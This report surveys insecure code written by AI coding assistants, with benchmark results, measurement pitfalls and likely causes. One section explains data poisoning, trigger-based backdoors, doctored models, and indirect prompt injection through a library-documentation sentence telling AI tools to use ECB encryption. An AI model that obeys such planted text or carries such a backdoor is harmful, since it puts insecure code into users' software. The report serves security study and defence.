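# Insecure code from AI coding assistants, accidental and planted

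## What do "insecure code" and "poisoning" mean for a code model?

AI coding assistants suggest, write and edit code for software developers. Each one uses a code model, which is a language model trained on large amounts of existing code. GitHub Copilot, for example, offers suggestions inside the editor while the developer types. Coding agents can also read and edit files and run programs by themselves until they finish a task. The code these assistants produce often works but still contains a security flaw.

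Research on these flaws falls into two largely separate lines. One measures what code models write when nobody has tampered with them. The other shows that an attacker who controls part of a model's training data can make the model write flawed code. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also separates the two in its taxonomy of attacks on AI, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which excludes failures that involve no adversary. A developer who receives an insecure suggestion isn't told whether the flaw is accidental or planted.

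### How a code model is made, and where outsiders come in

A code model predicts text. For any stretch of code it assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a short piece of text such as a bracket or part of a word. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that the token that really came next in the training text becomes more probable. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N and weights θ, training lowers the loss

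L(θ) = −(1/N) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If 60 of every 100 training examples in a certain situation continue with one function call and 40 with another, a model that fits the data perfectly gives the two calls probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The loss formula has no term for whether a call is safe, who wrote it, or why.

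Pretraining applies this objective to a very large, mixed body of text and code. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 68 papers, describes the usual next step as fine-tuning, or further training on smaller datasets for particular tasks. Companies often add a stage in between. In *The road to better completions* (October 2025), GitHub reports "mid-training" Copilot's completion model on public and internal code from nearly 10 million repositories (project folders with their history) in more than 600 programming languages.

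Anyone can publish a public repository, so anyone can write text that may end up in such a corpus. Web pages are similarly open. Vassilev and colleagues point out that a domain on a dataset's download list can change hands, and the new owner then decides what later downloads contain. Publishers can guard against this with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change when a file changes, but a hash doesn't help if the file was already bad when the publisher recorded the hash. GitHub curates its corpus and removes duplicates, which makes it harder for planted text to get in, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that finding poisoned data in a large corpus may be very difficult.

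Fine-tuning uses far less data. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), a report by two Microsoft teams, gives figures for the first phase of a newer Copilot model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers, used 17,454 examples. Reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training favours those that score well, used 65,914. For each task the model wrote eight candidate edits, and a grader scored each one or zero. The grader combined a second language model's judgement with fixed rules, including a rule that if code compiled before the edit, it must still compile afterwards.

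Coding agents train on whole projects. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (KwaiKAT Team, 2026) describes software that rebuilds code repositories as sandboxed environments, where tests check that a change fixes what was broken and leaves the rest working. Such tests reward working code, but they catch a security flaw only if someone wrote a test for it.

Outsiders also have some influence on fine-tuning. Vassilev and colleagues note that it may draw on contributions from a large number of people. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), the company can also train on data from people's use of Copilot, including prompts and code snippets, from 24 April 2026 unless they opt out. It does not train on the stored contents of private repositories.

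After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model's output depends on its prompt. The developer types only a small part of that prompt. The new Copilot model receives the current file, code the developer viewed recently, a history of recent edits and the line at the cursor. An agent may also read documentation, web pages and the output of programs. Anyone who wrote part of that text can affect the model's answer to the current request without access to the training data.

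### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and the ECB example

Counting insecure answers requires a definition of "insecure". NIST's glossary lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. In program code, a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

Security researchers classify such flaws with the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered public list that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each CWE number stands for a kind of mistake, such as failing to neutralise text that a visitor types into a web page. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses. A separate catalogue, CVE, lists vulnerabilities in particular products.

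Encryption gives a compact example. Suppose a clinic's developer wants to encrypt a file of test results. The standard cipher, AES, scrambles data in blocks of 16 bytes under a secret key, and a "mode of operation" is the rule for applying it to anything longer than one block. In Python, with a common cryptography library, the developer might write either of these lines:

```python
cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)   # insecure for this file
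cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_GCM)   # secure
```

Both use the same cipher and the same key, both produce output that looks like noise, and a program built on either will pass a test that encrypts a file and decrypts it again. The trouble with ECB, short for Electronic Codebook, is that it encrypts every block separately and in the same way. If Pᵢ is the i-th block of the original file and E_K is AES under the key K, the encrypted block is

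Cᵢ = E_K(Pᵢ)

AES never encrypts two different blocks to the same output under one key, because decryption would then be impossible. Two encrypted blocks are therefore equal exactly when the original blocks are equal. "result: negative" and "result: positive" are both 16 characters long, so each patient's result fills one block. In the table, each capital letter stands for 16 bytes that look like noise.

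| Patient | Original block | Encrypted with ECB | Encrypted with GCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | result: negative | A | F |
| 2 | result: negative | A | T |
| 3 | result: positive | B | K |
| 4 | result: negative | A | M |
| 5 | result: negative | A | R |

A thief who steals the ECB file without the key can see that patient 3's result differs from the others. If most results are negative, the thief can guess that patient 3 tested positive. A patient who knows their own result and their place in the file can work out everyone else's. A longer key would not help, because neither the thief nor the patient needs to break the cipher.

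GCM avoids the repetition by encrypting a counter that takes a new value for each block, and combining the result with the data bit by bit (⊕ is the "exclusive or" operation):

Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E_K(counterᵢ)

Identical blocks now encrypt differently, as long as no counter value repeats under the same key. GCM also computes a check value that reveals later changes to the file.

NIST's *Announcement of Proposal to Revise Special Publication 800-38A*, first released in 2022, describes the use of ECB for confidential information as "a severe security vulnerability". Using ECB falls under number 327 on the CWE list, the use of a broken or risky cryptographic algorithm. MITRE's *CWE-327* cites a real case of an industrial control protocol with an ECB mode that "leaks patterns in messages".

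ECB still has legitimate uses. When NIST (2023) decided to restrict the mode, it kept an exception for uses that other NIST standards specifically allow, including a challenge-response protocol. So the call to ECB that is a vulnerability in the clinic's program may be harmless in another. A count of insecure answers therefore depends in part on what the tester assumes about the surrounding program.

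### One line, two histories

Suppose a company has trained a code model on public repositories, many of which use ECB because programmers followed old tutorials, copied an example that ran, or were encrypting something that did not matter. When the clinic's developer starts a function for encrypting test results, the model completes it with `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)`. Nobody intended this; the model reproduced a pattern that was common in its training data.

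Suppose instead that an attacker who wants to read other people's encrypted files has arranged for part of the company's training data to favour ECB. The company doesn't notice and trains its model as usual. When the clinic's developer starts the same function, the model completes it with `AES.new(key, AES.MODE_ECB)`.

ECB is a realistic choice for an attacker. Schuster, Song and colleagues used it as one of their examples in *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), an early experiment in poisoning code-completion models.

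The two suggestions are identical. Static analysis, which checks code for known weakness patterns without running it, would flag both in the same way. MITRE rates it highly effective against CWE-327. A thief could also exploit the clinic's file equally well in either case. The suggestions match because the training formula depends on how often ECB follows in a given situation, not on the reasons. Any difference must lie in the history of the training data or in the range of situations in which the model writes ECB.

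The two causes can also add up. A model might choose ECB for 30 of 100 encryption requests without any interference, and for 50 after an attacker has interfered. The attacker is responsible for the extra 20, but nobody can tell which suggestions those are. To detect the interference, an investigator would need to know what the model would have done without it, and the clinic's developer has no way of knowing that.

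The remaining questions are whether anyone can tell from a model's behaviour if its flaws were accidental or planted, and whether the remedy depends on the answer.

### Data poisoning, backdoors and malicious prompts

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or altering training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A repository full of code that uses ECB encryption is ordinary bad data unless its author put it there to influence a model.

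Poisoning can work without any special cue. In the clinic example, every developer who asks this model for encryption is then more likely to get ECB. The effect is still limited to encryption code, because a function that sorts a list doesn't use ECB. Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a web application in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*. The clean model suggests the framework's own function for displaying a page. The poisoned model suggests a call that is also valid code but skips the built-in protection, which lets an attacker run scripts in a visitor's browser.

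A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain cue, called the trigger. With a backdoor, the clinic's developer would usually get GCM, and would get ECB only when the trigger was in the file. Poisoning without a trigger raises the chance of an insecure answer across ordinary prompts for the task. A backdoor raises that chance only for prompts that contain the trigger and leaves it roughly unchanged for the rest. A tester who tries a thousand ordinary encryption requests therefore has a fair chance of noticing poisoning without a trigger, but could miss a backdoor completely.

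Researchers use these words differently, which makes their papers hard to compare. Yan and colleagues first define poisoning as the variant without a trigger, then use "poisoning attack" for both variants for simplicity. In Chen and colleagues' glossary, a poisoned sample always contains a trigger, which leaves no term for poisoning without one. This report uses "data poisoning" for both variants and "backdoor" only for the one with a trigger.

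An attacker can also change the model itself instead of its training data, for instance by offering a doctored model for download. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning. They cite research in which backdoors in such models survived both the new owner's fine-tuning and additional safety training, so a company that builds on someone else's model may inherit its backdoors.

Malicious text in a prompt differs from poisoning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can hide instructions in material that looks like data. This is called prompt injection, and it is indirect when the text reaches the model through a file or web page that the attacker controls. Suppose the clinic's coding agent reads the documentation of a downloaded library, and a sentence in it tells AI tools to encrypt with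 ECB. The agent may comply and write the same insecure line into the clinic's program. The developer can remove the cause by deleting the sentence and starting a new session, and other customers of the same model never encountered it. A poisoned model's behaviour is present in every session and for every customer, whatever files they keep.

The boundary is less firm over time. Since GitHub's April 2026 change, a prompt may become training data, so text that misled one session could in principle help shape a later model.

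## How often do untampered models write vulnerable code?

An investigator who suspects tampering needs to know how often a code model would write vulnerable code without it. This baseline rate is the share of a model's answers that are vulnerable under ordinary prompts. Since 2021, researchers have measured it in many untampered models, meaning models whose training data and weights no adversary has altered. Their results range from about a quarter of answers to about four fifths. Much of the variation comes from which tasks researchers choose, how they check the code and how they count.

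Researchers usually have to assume that the commercial or downloadable models they test are untampered, because they can rarely inspect what went into them. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (Morkonda, Selim and Assal, 2026) even lists malicious code from attackers among the causes of GitHub Copilot's flaws, but the poisoning research it cites is experimental and doesn't document any poisoning of Copilot's own data.

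### Copilot in 2021 and 2023

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) published the best-known count, also one of the earliest, in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. They tested a preview version of Copilot soon after its release, writing 89 short, unfinished programs and asking for up to 25 ways to complete each one. After they removed duplicates and code that would not compile, 1,689 programs remained, of which about 40% were vulnerable.

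| Group of scenarios | Scenarios | Programs | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different weaknesses, in Python and C | 54 | 1,084 | 44% |
| Variations on one database task, in Python | 17 | 407 | 37% |
| Hardware designs, in the language Verilog | 18 | 198 | 28% |

For the first group, the researchers started from MITRE's 2021 list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses, dropped seven that their method could not examine, and wrote three scenarios for each of the other 18. They designed every scenario so that a naive but working answer could contain the weakness. In one, Copilot had to write a web page that runs `ping` on an address the visitor supplies. If the program puts the address into the command unchecked, a visitor can add a second command and the server will run it. Copilot wrote 23 programs for this scenario, and 15 had the flaw. Across the scenarios, 50% of the C programs were vulnerable,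 compared with 38% of the Python programs. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios.

The 40% is the share of distinct programs that contained the weakness their scenario targeted, not the chance that Copilot's next suggestion contains a flaw. The researchers removed duplicates, so an answer that Copilot gave twenty times counted once. They checked each program only for the targeted weakness, and they counted doubtful cases as safe, such as a program that assembled a dangerous database command but stopped before running it. Both rules lower the figure, while the choice of scenarios raises it. The researchers did not test whether the programs did what the prompt asked.

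Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the Python scenarios for different weaknesses with a newer Copilot. Overall, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 36.54% to 27.25%. In scenarios about storing passwords, it fell from 40 of 61 programs to 3 of 46, but in scenarios about loading untrusted YAML data, it rose from 20 of 68 to 35 of 57. GitHub had meanwhile added a filter against some common mistakes, including passwords written directly into the code, and Majdinasab and colleagues no longer found vulnerable programs of that kind.

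Differences in measurement may explain some of the improvement. The replication used a newer version of the scanner, which could no longer run two of the original custom checks, and it applied a stricter rule for removing duplicates. In one of the password scenarios, most of the new programs contained errors, and the researchers marked those programs as not vulnerable. The replication's baseline is also slightly off. Pearce and colleagues counted 219 vulnerable Python programs out of 571, or 38.35%, but the replication's table lists one vulnerable program in a scenario where the original has eleven. Copilot probably became safer against some weaknesses between the two studies, but the nine-point drop is a poor measure of how much.

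### Scanning the code or attacking it

Both Copilot studies relied mainly on static analysis with GitHub's CodeQL scanner, and used manual inspection where CodeQL had no suitable rule. CodeQL can trace whether text from a visitor reaches a dangerous operation such as a database command. Static analysis takes little effort to repeat, because the same rules work on any number of programs, and it can cover parts of a program that a test run never reaches. But scanners raise false alarms and miss real flaws. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) point out in *BaxBench* that detection also varies between programming languages and frameworks (ready-made skeletons for programs). A model may therefore look safer in one language only because the scanner detects flaws less well in that language.

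The alternative is an exploit test, in which the researcher runs the generated program and attacks it. One BaxBench task is to build a web calculator that receives an expression as text and returns the result. The shortest way to build it is to pass the text to `eval`, a function in many languages that runs whatever it receives as code. This calculator returns 4 for "2+2", so it passes a functional test. An exploit test sends it code instead of a sum and checks whether the server ran it, which would prove that the vulnerability is real.

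A program that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to another, so exploit tests give only an upper bound on security, and the bound can be loose. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to write new attacks for the 28 BaxBench applications. On the same set of generated programs, the new attacks flagged more than twice as many insecure programs as attacks written by human experts did. The researchers checked all 71 new attacks by hand and found only one unsound. The new attacks also missed 164 insecure programs that the experts' attacks had caught, mostly because they did not look for passwords stored as plain text.

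Exploit tests can be unfair too. Von Arx and colleagues found that attacks that try to exhaust a server's resources were often spurious in both sets, because the task didn't specify how much load the program should withstand. They left these attacks out of their main results.

A third method lies between the two. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, combined pattern matching with a constraint solver, which is software that searches for values that make a formula true. Their typical case is this line of C, which reserves memory for n whole numbers:

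```c
int* buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
```

Each number takes 4 bytes, so the program should reserve 4n bytes. But 32-bit arithmetic can only count up to 2³² − 1 and then starts again from zero. The solver looks for an n that causes this, and finds one such as n = 2³⁰ + 1:

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which wraps around to 4

The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one number, and then tries to store more than a billion numbers. On a smaller sample of programs, six established scanners together missed 88 of the 90 flaws that the solver had proved in this way. CodeQL, the scanner used in the Copilot studies, caught none of them.

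That result shows a real gap in the scanners, but a "proved" flaw may not be exploitable, because the solver lets n take any value. If another part of the program limits n to 1,000, there is nothing to exploit, and on most current computers this multiplication uses 64 bits and would not wrap around at this n. Blain and Noiseux confirmed six of seven selected flaws by running the code, but in small test programs built for the purpose. As with ECB encryption, whether a line is a vulnerability depends on the program around it.

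### One result, several headlines

A program that does nothing is perfectly secure, so a security score means little without a test of whether the code works. Newer benchmarks test both on the same answers. Suppose a model gives N answers, C of them pass the functional tests, and S of them pass the functional tests and also withstand every attack. Then:

- the share of correct answers is C / N
- the share of answers that are correct and secure is S / N
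- the share of correct answers that are insecure is (C − S) / C

Vero and colleagues call the first two pass@1 and sec_pass@1, where the 1 stands for a single attempt at each task.

For example, suppose 80 of 100 programs work, and 30 of those 80 are exploitable. The other 50 are both correct and secure. Suppose also that 10 of the 20 broken programs are exploitable.

| What the headline reports | Calculation | Result |
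|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| Correct and secure | 50 / 100 | 50% |
| Insecure among correct answers | 30 / 80 | 37.5% |
| Insecure among all answers | 40 / 100 | 40% |

The same results can support both a report that a model fails half the time and a report that most of its working code is secure, depending on whether broken programs are counted. Pearce and colleagues did not test whether the code worked, so their 40% is not limited to working programs. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) describes one run on the 28 BaxBench applications that produced 26 working programs, of which 17 were also secure. That means 61% of the 28 were correct and secure, and 35% of the working programs were insecure. The paper also reports 39% insecure, a figure that counts broken programs but leaves out five whose security tests did not finish.

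The share of answers that are both correct and secure measures how often a developer can use an answer as it stands. For comparison with a poisoned model, the share of insecure answers among the correct ones is usually more informative, since it doesn't fall merely because a model writes more broken code. However, it can make a weak model look safer than a strong one if the weak model solves only the easy tasks and those tasks have few security problems.

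### Results from exploit tests

BaxBench tests whether a model can write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Vero and colleagues combined 28 applications with 14 frameworks to get 392 tasks, and they attacked the resulting programs to test for 13 types of weakness. Of the 11 models they tested in early 2025, OpenAI's o1 had the highest share of working programs, at 60%. OpenAI's smaller o3-mini had the highest share that were both correct and secure, at 35%. On average, the researchers could break into about half of each model's working programs.

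By late 2025 the best scores were much higher. Von Arx and colleagues found that 81% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's programs worked and 60% both worked and were secure, so about a quarter of its working programs were insecure. Their test left out the resource attacks, which made it somewhat more lenient than the original. They then used their automated method to build AutoBaxBench, a set of 40 new applications with new attacks. On this set, 83% of the same model's programs worked but only 36% both worked and were secure, so more than half of its working programs were insecure.

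Both tests used the same model, and only the applications and the attacks changed. The new applications expose more functions on average, which gives an attacker more places to try, and the automated attacks are more thorough. On the ten largest applications, the share of programs that were both correct and secure fell to 25%, although 83% still worked.

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests coding agents on existing applications rather than new ones. "Vibe coding" is slang for letting an agent write software with little review. The study's benchmark, SusVibes, contains 186 tasks in open-source Python projects that average 236,000 lines. For each task, the researchers took a project from just before its developers fixed a vulnerability, deleted the affected feature, and had an agent rewrite it from a plain description. They used the project's existing tests to check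 whether the feature worked, and the tests its developers had added with the fix to check whether the agent had repeated the old mistake. They reviewed these security tests by hand and loosened any that would have failed a safe solution merely because it differed from the developers' own.

One task comes from Django, a popular web framework, and asks for the function that checks a password at login. A safe version takes about the same time whether or not there is a usable password to check. The agent's version did everything the description asked for, but it returned immediately when there was no usable password, so an attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames exist.

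The most capable combination, the agent SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 57.0% of tasks and working, secure code for 11.8%, so 79% of its working answers had the old vulnerability or something close enough to fail the same tests. This happened even though the agents' instructions included a general reminder to consider security. (Endor Labs' *Is AI coding safe?* gives 61% and 10.5%, the figures from the paper's first version.)

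SusVibes shows how a weaker model can look safer when only working answers are counted. In the same agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced working code for only 18.3% of tasks and secure code for 6.5%, both lower than Claude's scores. Yet 64% of its working answers were insecure, compared with 79% of Claude's. Easier tasks don't fully explain this difference, because when Zhao and colleagues compared answers on tasks that all the models had solved, 30.4% of Gemini's were secure, compared with 18.3% of Claude's. A developer who wanted usable code would still have done better with Claude.

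### Results from static analysis

The studies that rely on scanners tend to use shorter tasks. *Broken by Default* has the largest set, with 500 prompts for each of seven models. Its tool flagged 55.8% of the 3,500 answers, and the solver supplied a concrete value for a little over half of those. The rate was 87% for prompts about integer arithmetic and 25% for prompts about cryptography. The models tested are mostly small or older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, and almost all the arithmetic findings assume that inputs can take any value.

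Morkonda and colleagues at Carleton University gave 81 Python prompts to seven older tools, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Amazon CodeWhisperer. All seven wrote vulnerable code, and most of the vulnerabilities were of high or critical severity. The severity result is weak evidence about the tools, because the researchers assigned severity by type of weakness and 75 of the 81 prompts targeted a type they had rated high or critical. CodeQL found nothing for six of the twelve types, so the researchers used GPT-4o to look for those in its own code as well as the other tools' code.

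Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, has tested more than 150 models with the same short tasks. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) covers 80 tasks in four programming languages, each of which leaves room for one of four weaknesses. The company's own scanner judged 55% of the answers secure. The average hides two very different groups:

| Weakness | Answers judged secure |
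|---|---|
| Broken or risky cryptography (the category that includes ECB) | 86% |
| SQL injection: a visitor's text becomes part of a database command | 82% |
| Cross-site scripting: a visitor's text runs as code in someone else's browser | 15% |
| Log injection: a visitor's text forges entries in the program's log | 13% |

Testing the same models on only the first two would have given Veracode a headline figure of about 84%, compared with about 14% for only the last two. The four rates average 49%, and the update does not explain why its overall figure is higher. The low rates also call for some caution, because a scanner that checks one function can't detect whether the rest of the program cleans the text before or after.

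### Has security improved along with correctness?

In Veracode's tests, the share of secure answers has stayed between 45% and 55% since 2023. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-5 models with extended reasoning, which gave secure answers 70% to 72% of the time. The share of answers with correct syntax rose from about 50% to over 95% over the same period, but correct syntax only means that the code is well formed, and Veracode did not test whether the programs worked.

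SusVibes allows a better comparison because it tests function and security together, and Endor Labs, another security company, has kept running it on new agents. In the table below, the scores up to April 2026 come from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*. The September scores come from two reports by Compagna, a member of its staff, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (2026). The last column is calculated from the other two.

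| Agent and model | Tested in 2026 | Correct | Correct and secure | Insecure among correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February | 55.3% | 7.8% | 86% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 78.2% | 10.6% | 86% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April | 84.9% | 24.0% | 72% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | September | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |

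Correctness improved before security did. Between the first two rows, the share of working answers rose by 23 points, but a working answer was just as likely to be insecure as before. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar with Google's models. In SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but security improved much less. In the two other agents, its working answers were less secure than Gemini 2.5 Pro's. From GPT-5.5 to Fable 5.1, by contrast, correctness hardly changed, while the share of answers that were both correct and secure rose by more than half.

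This probably explains most of the disagreement with Veracode. The newest models in its spring update are GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, and SusVibes results had not changed much up to that point either. The claim that security has not improved is fairly accurate for models from early 2026 but out of date for those from September. Even so, more than half of the working answers from the best of the September models failed the security tests.

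The individual scores are approximate. SusVibes uses public projects, so a model may reproduce the original fix from its training data. Endor Labs removes answers that show signs of this, which lowered Fable 5.1's security score by four points, from 41.3%, and the older Opus 5's by fourteen. Endor Labs has also revised its published results. *Claude Opus 4.7 sets new records* announced a security score of 22.9% for that model in the agent Cursor, but the leaderboard shows 18.4% after the corrections for scoring errors and memorised fixes described in *Recall, not reasoning*. With about 200 tasks, chance alone gives a score like Fable 5.1's a margin of error of roughly seven points either way, so the three-point gap between it and GPT-6 Astra doesn't establish which is safer. The rise from 8% to 37% is far too large to be due to chance.

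*AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a separate study by Ilya Kabanov, which the security company Checkmarx paid for. Kabanov tested four models from the first half of 2026, including GPT-5.5, on SusVibes and on an older benchmark of short snippets. They solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, and 24% to 36% of the answers were also free of the flaw that the task was designed to expose. Endor Labs, which removes memorised answers, scored the same four models between 14.5% and 24%. Companies that sell security tools have paid for or carried out most of this recent testing, and they have an interest in alarming results. But Zhao and colleagues, all but one of whom work at universities, found even worse rates with older models. The other works for the company HydroX AI, which supported part of the research. Endor Labs has also published the improvement as prominently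 as the failures.

### Are human programmers any better?

The scores so far have no human baseline. Asare and colleagues attempted a comparison in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) by testing Copilot at places where human developers had written a vulnerability and later fixed it. According to the summary by Majdinasab and colleagues, Copilot repeated the vulnerability in 33% of cases, wrote the fixed version in 25%, and wrote code resembling neither in the other 42%.

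The humans had been wrong every time because the sample included only places where a human had made a mistake, so this result doesn't show that Copilot writes safer code. The sample left out thousands of similar functions that humans wrote safely on the first attempt, and Copilot might have failed on some of those. The 42% of outputs that differ from both versions can also have vulnerabilities of their own.

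SusVibes has the same bias. It includes only tasks that human developers originally got wrong, 186 in all, so Fable 5.1's score of 37% beats the first human attempts but doesn't show that the model is better than people. The tasks are useful for comparing one model with another. To compare models with people, researchers would need to give both the same tasks, chosen without regard to who had failed them, and attack all the resulting programs in the same way.

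### Why the test rates are not everyday rates

Nearly all these studies use tasks that leave room for a particular flaw. This makes sense for a test, because a request to sort a list of names would reveal nothing about security. But developers ask for a lot of code like that. If w_k is the share of requests of type k, and r_k is how often the model's answers to such requests are vulnerable, the overall rate is

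r = Σₖ w_k r_k

A benchmark measures r_k for the types it includes, and that selection also fixes the weights w_k. Everyday use has different weights. Suppose that 5% of a developer's requests leave room for a vulnerability and the model writes vulnerable code for 40% of those. Then 2% of all its answers are vulnerable. If 25% of requests leave room for one, 10% of its answers are vulnerable. These weights are invented. None of the benchmarks measures the real ones, which will differ between someone who builds login pages and someone who draws charts.

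Investigators can't use a published rate of vulnerable code as a universal baseline. Veracode's results show that changing the type of task can change the rate from 14% to 87% with no change in the model. A difference between a suspected model and a clean one is meaningful only if both were given the same prompts and their code was checked in the same way.

A low everyday rate can still add up. If each answer has a 2% chance of being vulnerable, and the chances are independent, a program that contains 100 such answers has at least one vulnerability with probability

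1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

This is only a rough guide, because a model tends to repeat the same coding patterns within a project, so the chances are not independent.

Two studies tried to get closer to ordinary use. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, had three chatbots write scripts for office tasks such as sending templated emails or sorting files into folders. They found vulnerabilities in all nine scripts. However, they used another AI tool, Claude Code, as the reviewer and told it to explain the security problems it found and list at most five. It listed exactly five for every script, 45 in total, including unused code and a missing time limit on web requests. The study had no script known to be safe for comparison, so we can't tell how many problems the tool would have listed in safe code.

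Fu and colleagues have stronger evidence in *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023). They collected code that Copilot had written and developers had used in projects on GitHub, and found that around 36% of the pieces had at least one weakness, across 42 CWE types. This doesn't confirm the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found two years earlier, because the two studies measured different things. Fu and colleagues checked each piece of code for every weakness they could find, including poor handling of unusual conditions, which is often harmless, while Pearce and colleagues looked for a single dangerous weakness in programs they had designed to elicit it.

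## Why do untampered models write insecure code, and what reduces it?

Researchers offer four main explanations for these failure rates. The public code that models learn from contains the same flaws, developers' requests rarely mention security, training rewards code that works, and models copy what they find in the project around them. All four can be true at once, but the evidence is strongest for copying, because researchers can change the surrounding code and keep everything else the same. That is much harder with the training data of a large commercial model.

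### Flawed code in the training data

A model that learns to predict code reproduces common patterns, so if a flaw is common in public code, the model should write it often. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) treats this as the root of the problem. Blain and Noiseux argue the same for their C example, where a program reserves too little memory because a multiplication wraps around. They point out that most C code on the internet has no guard against this, and the models usually leave the guard out too. That fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because they did not vary the training data.

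*Taught by the Flawed* (Xia, 2025) compared two models trained on different data. One was trained on an existing collection of Python functions, and the other only on the functions in that collection in which a static analysis tool had found no vulnerability. The second model wrote code with fewer security problems, and its code was correct about as often. At least part of the insecurity therefore comes from the training data. However, this kind of filter removes only what the tool can detect, and scanners missed almost all of the memory flaws that Blain and Noiseux proved to exist. ECB encryption is also hard to filter out because the same line of code is harmless in some programs.

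Differences between programming languages may point to the same cause. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security consultancy IOActive, ran 730 prompts through 27 models and products. The detectors flagged security flaws in 97.8% of the Dockerfiles, which are recipes for setting up a server, but in only 0.3% of the programs in Solidity, a language for blockchain contracts. Flood suggests that the blockchain community's emphasis on security audits improved the training data. But the tasks also differ between languages, and the detectors may miss more flaws in Solidity.

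### Requests that leave security out

A developer who asks for a function that encrypts test results usually describes what it should do, not which attacks it must withstand. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks in C++, Java and Python. On average, 21.8% of the answers were safe. When the researchers added an instruction to write secure code, 84.3% were safe. The models had no extra training in between, so they were already capable of writing the safer code.

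The jump is unusually large because some of the tasks explicitly ask for something unsafe, such as copying a long text into a short stretch of memory with a C function that doesn't check the length. Without a hint, a model that follows such a request exactly fails. The researchers trained a small language model to judge which answers were safe, and it agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of generated Python code.

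Requests can also carry security information without using the word "security". Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Security*, deleted one phrase or clause at a time from 150 ordinary programming requests. They gave the original and shortened versions to three open models and scanned the resulting code with CodeQL. In Python, the share of vulnerable answers rose from 41% to 45% for one model, from 38% to 45% for another and from 37% to 39% for the third. Deleting a word that introduces a condition, such as "how" or "when", seemed to have a much larger effect, and 70% to 85% of those answers were vulnerable.

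This is weak evidence that the deleted words caused the flaws. Each model answered the original requests only 150 times, so a rise of a few percentage points could be due to chance. The extreme percentages are consistent with a group of only 27 shortened requests, which may come from a few tasks that were already risky. The researchers also found more flaws when they deleted something late in a request, but only long requests have a sixth or seventh sentence, and long requests may describe more dangerous programs.

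Prompts that don't mention security cannot fully explain why models write insecure code. The agents that Zhao and colleagues tested had a general reminder to consider security, but most of their working answers were still insecure.

### Training that rewards working code

If none of the tests used in reinforcement learning check for security, working code earns the same score whether or not it is secure, so training doesn't favour secure code.

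The evidence for this cause is indirect. In the early 2026 results on SusVibes, correctness improved before security did, as expected if training rewards only working code. Flawed training data could produce the same pattern, since insecure public code usually works. Separating the two explanations would require training the same model with and without security tests in the reward, then comparing the code.

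### Imitation of the code at hand

Before a coding agent writes code, it reads parts of the project to see how they work and which conventions they follow. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether flaws spread this way. They gave agents identical tasks and changed only the security of code elsewhere in the project.

The more controlled of their two experiments has 96 tasks, which cover 24 small web applications in four frameworks each. In each task, the agent builds one application in a project that may already contain up to five others, none of which the new one needs. In one version of the project, the existing applications have kinds of vulnerabilities that could also occur in the new one. In a second version, the researchers have fixed those vulnerabilities, and in a third there are no other applications. The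 researchers ran functional tests and exploit tests on the agent's application.

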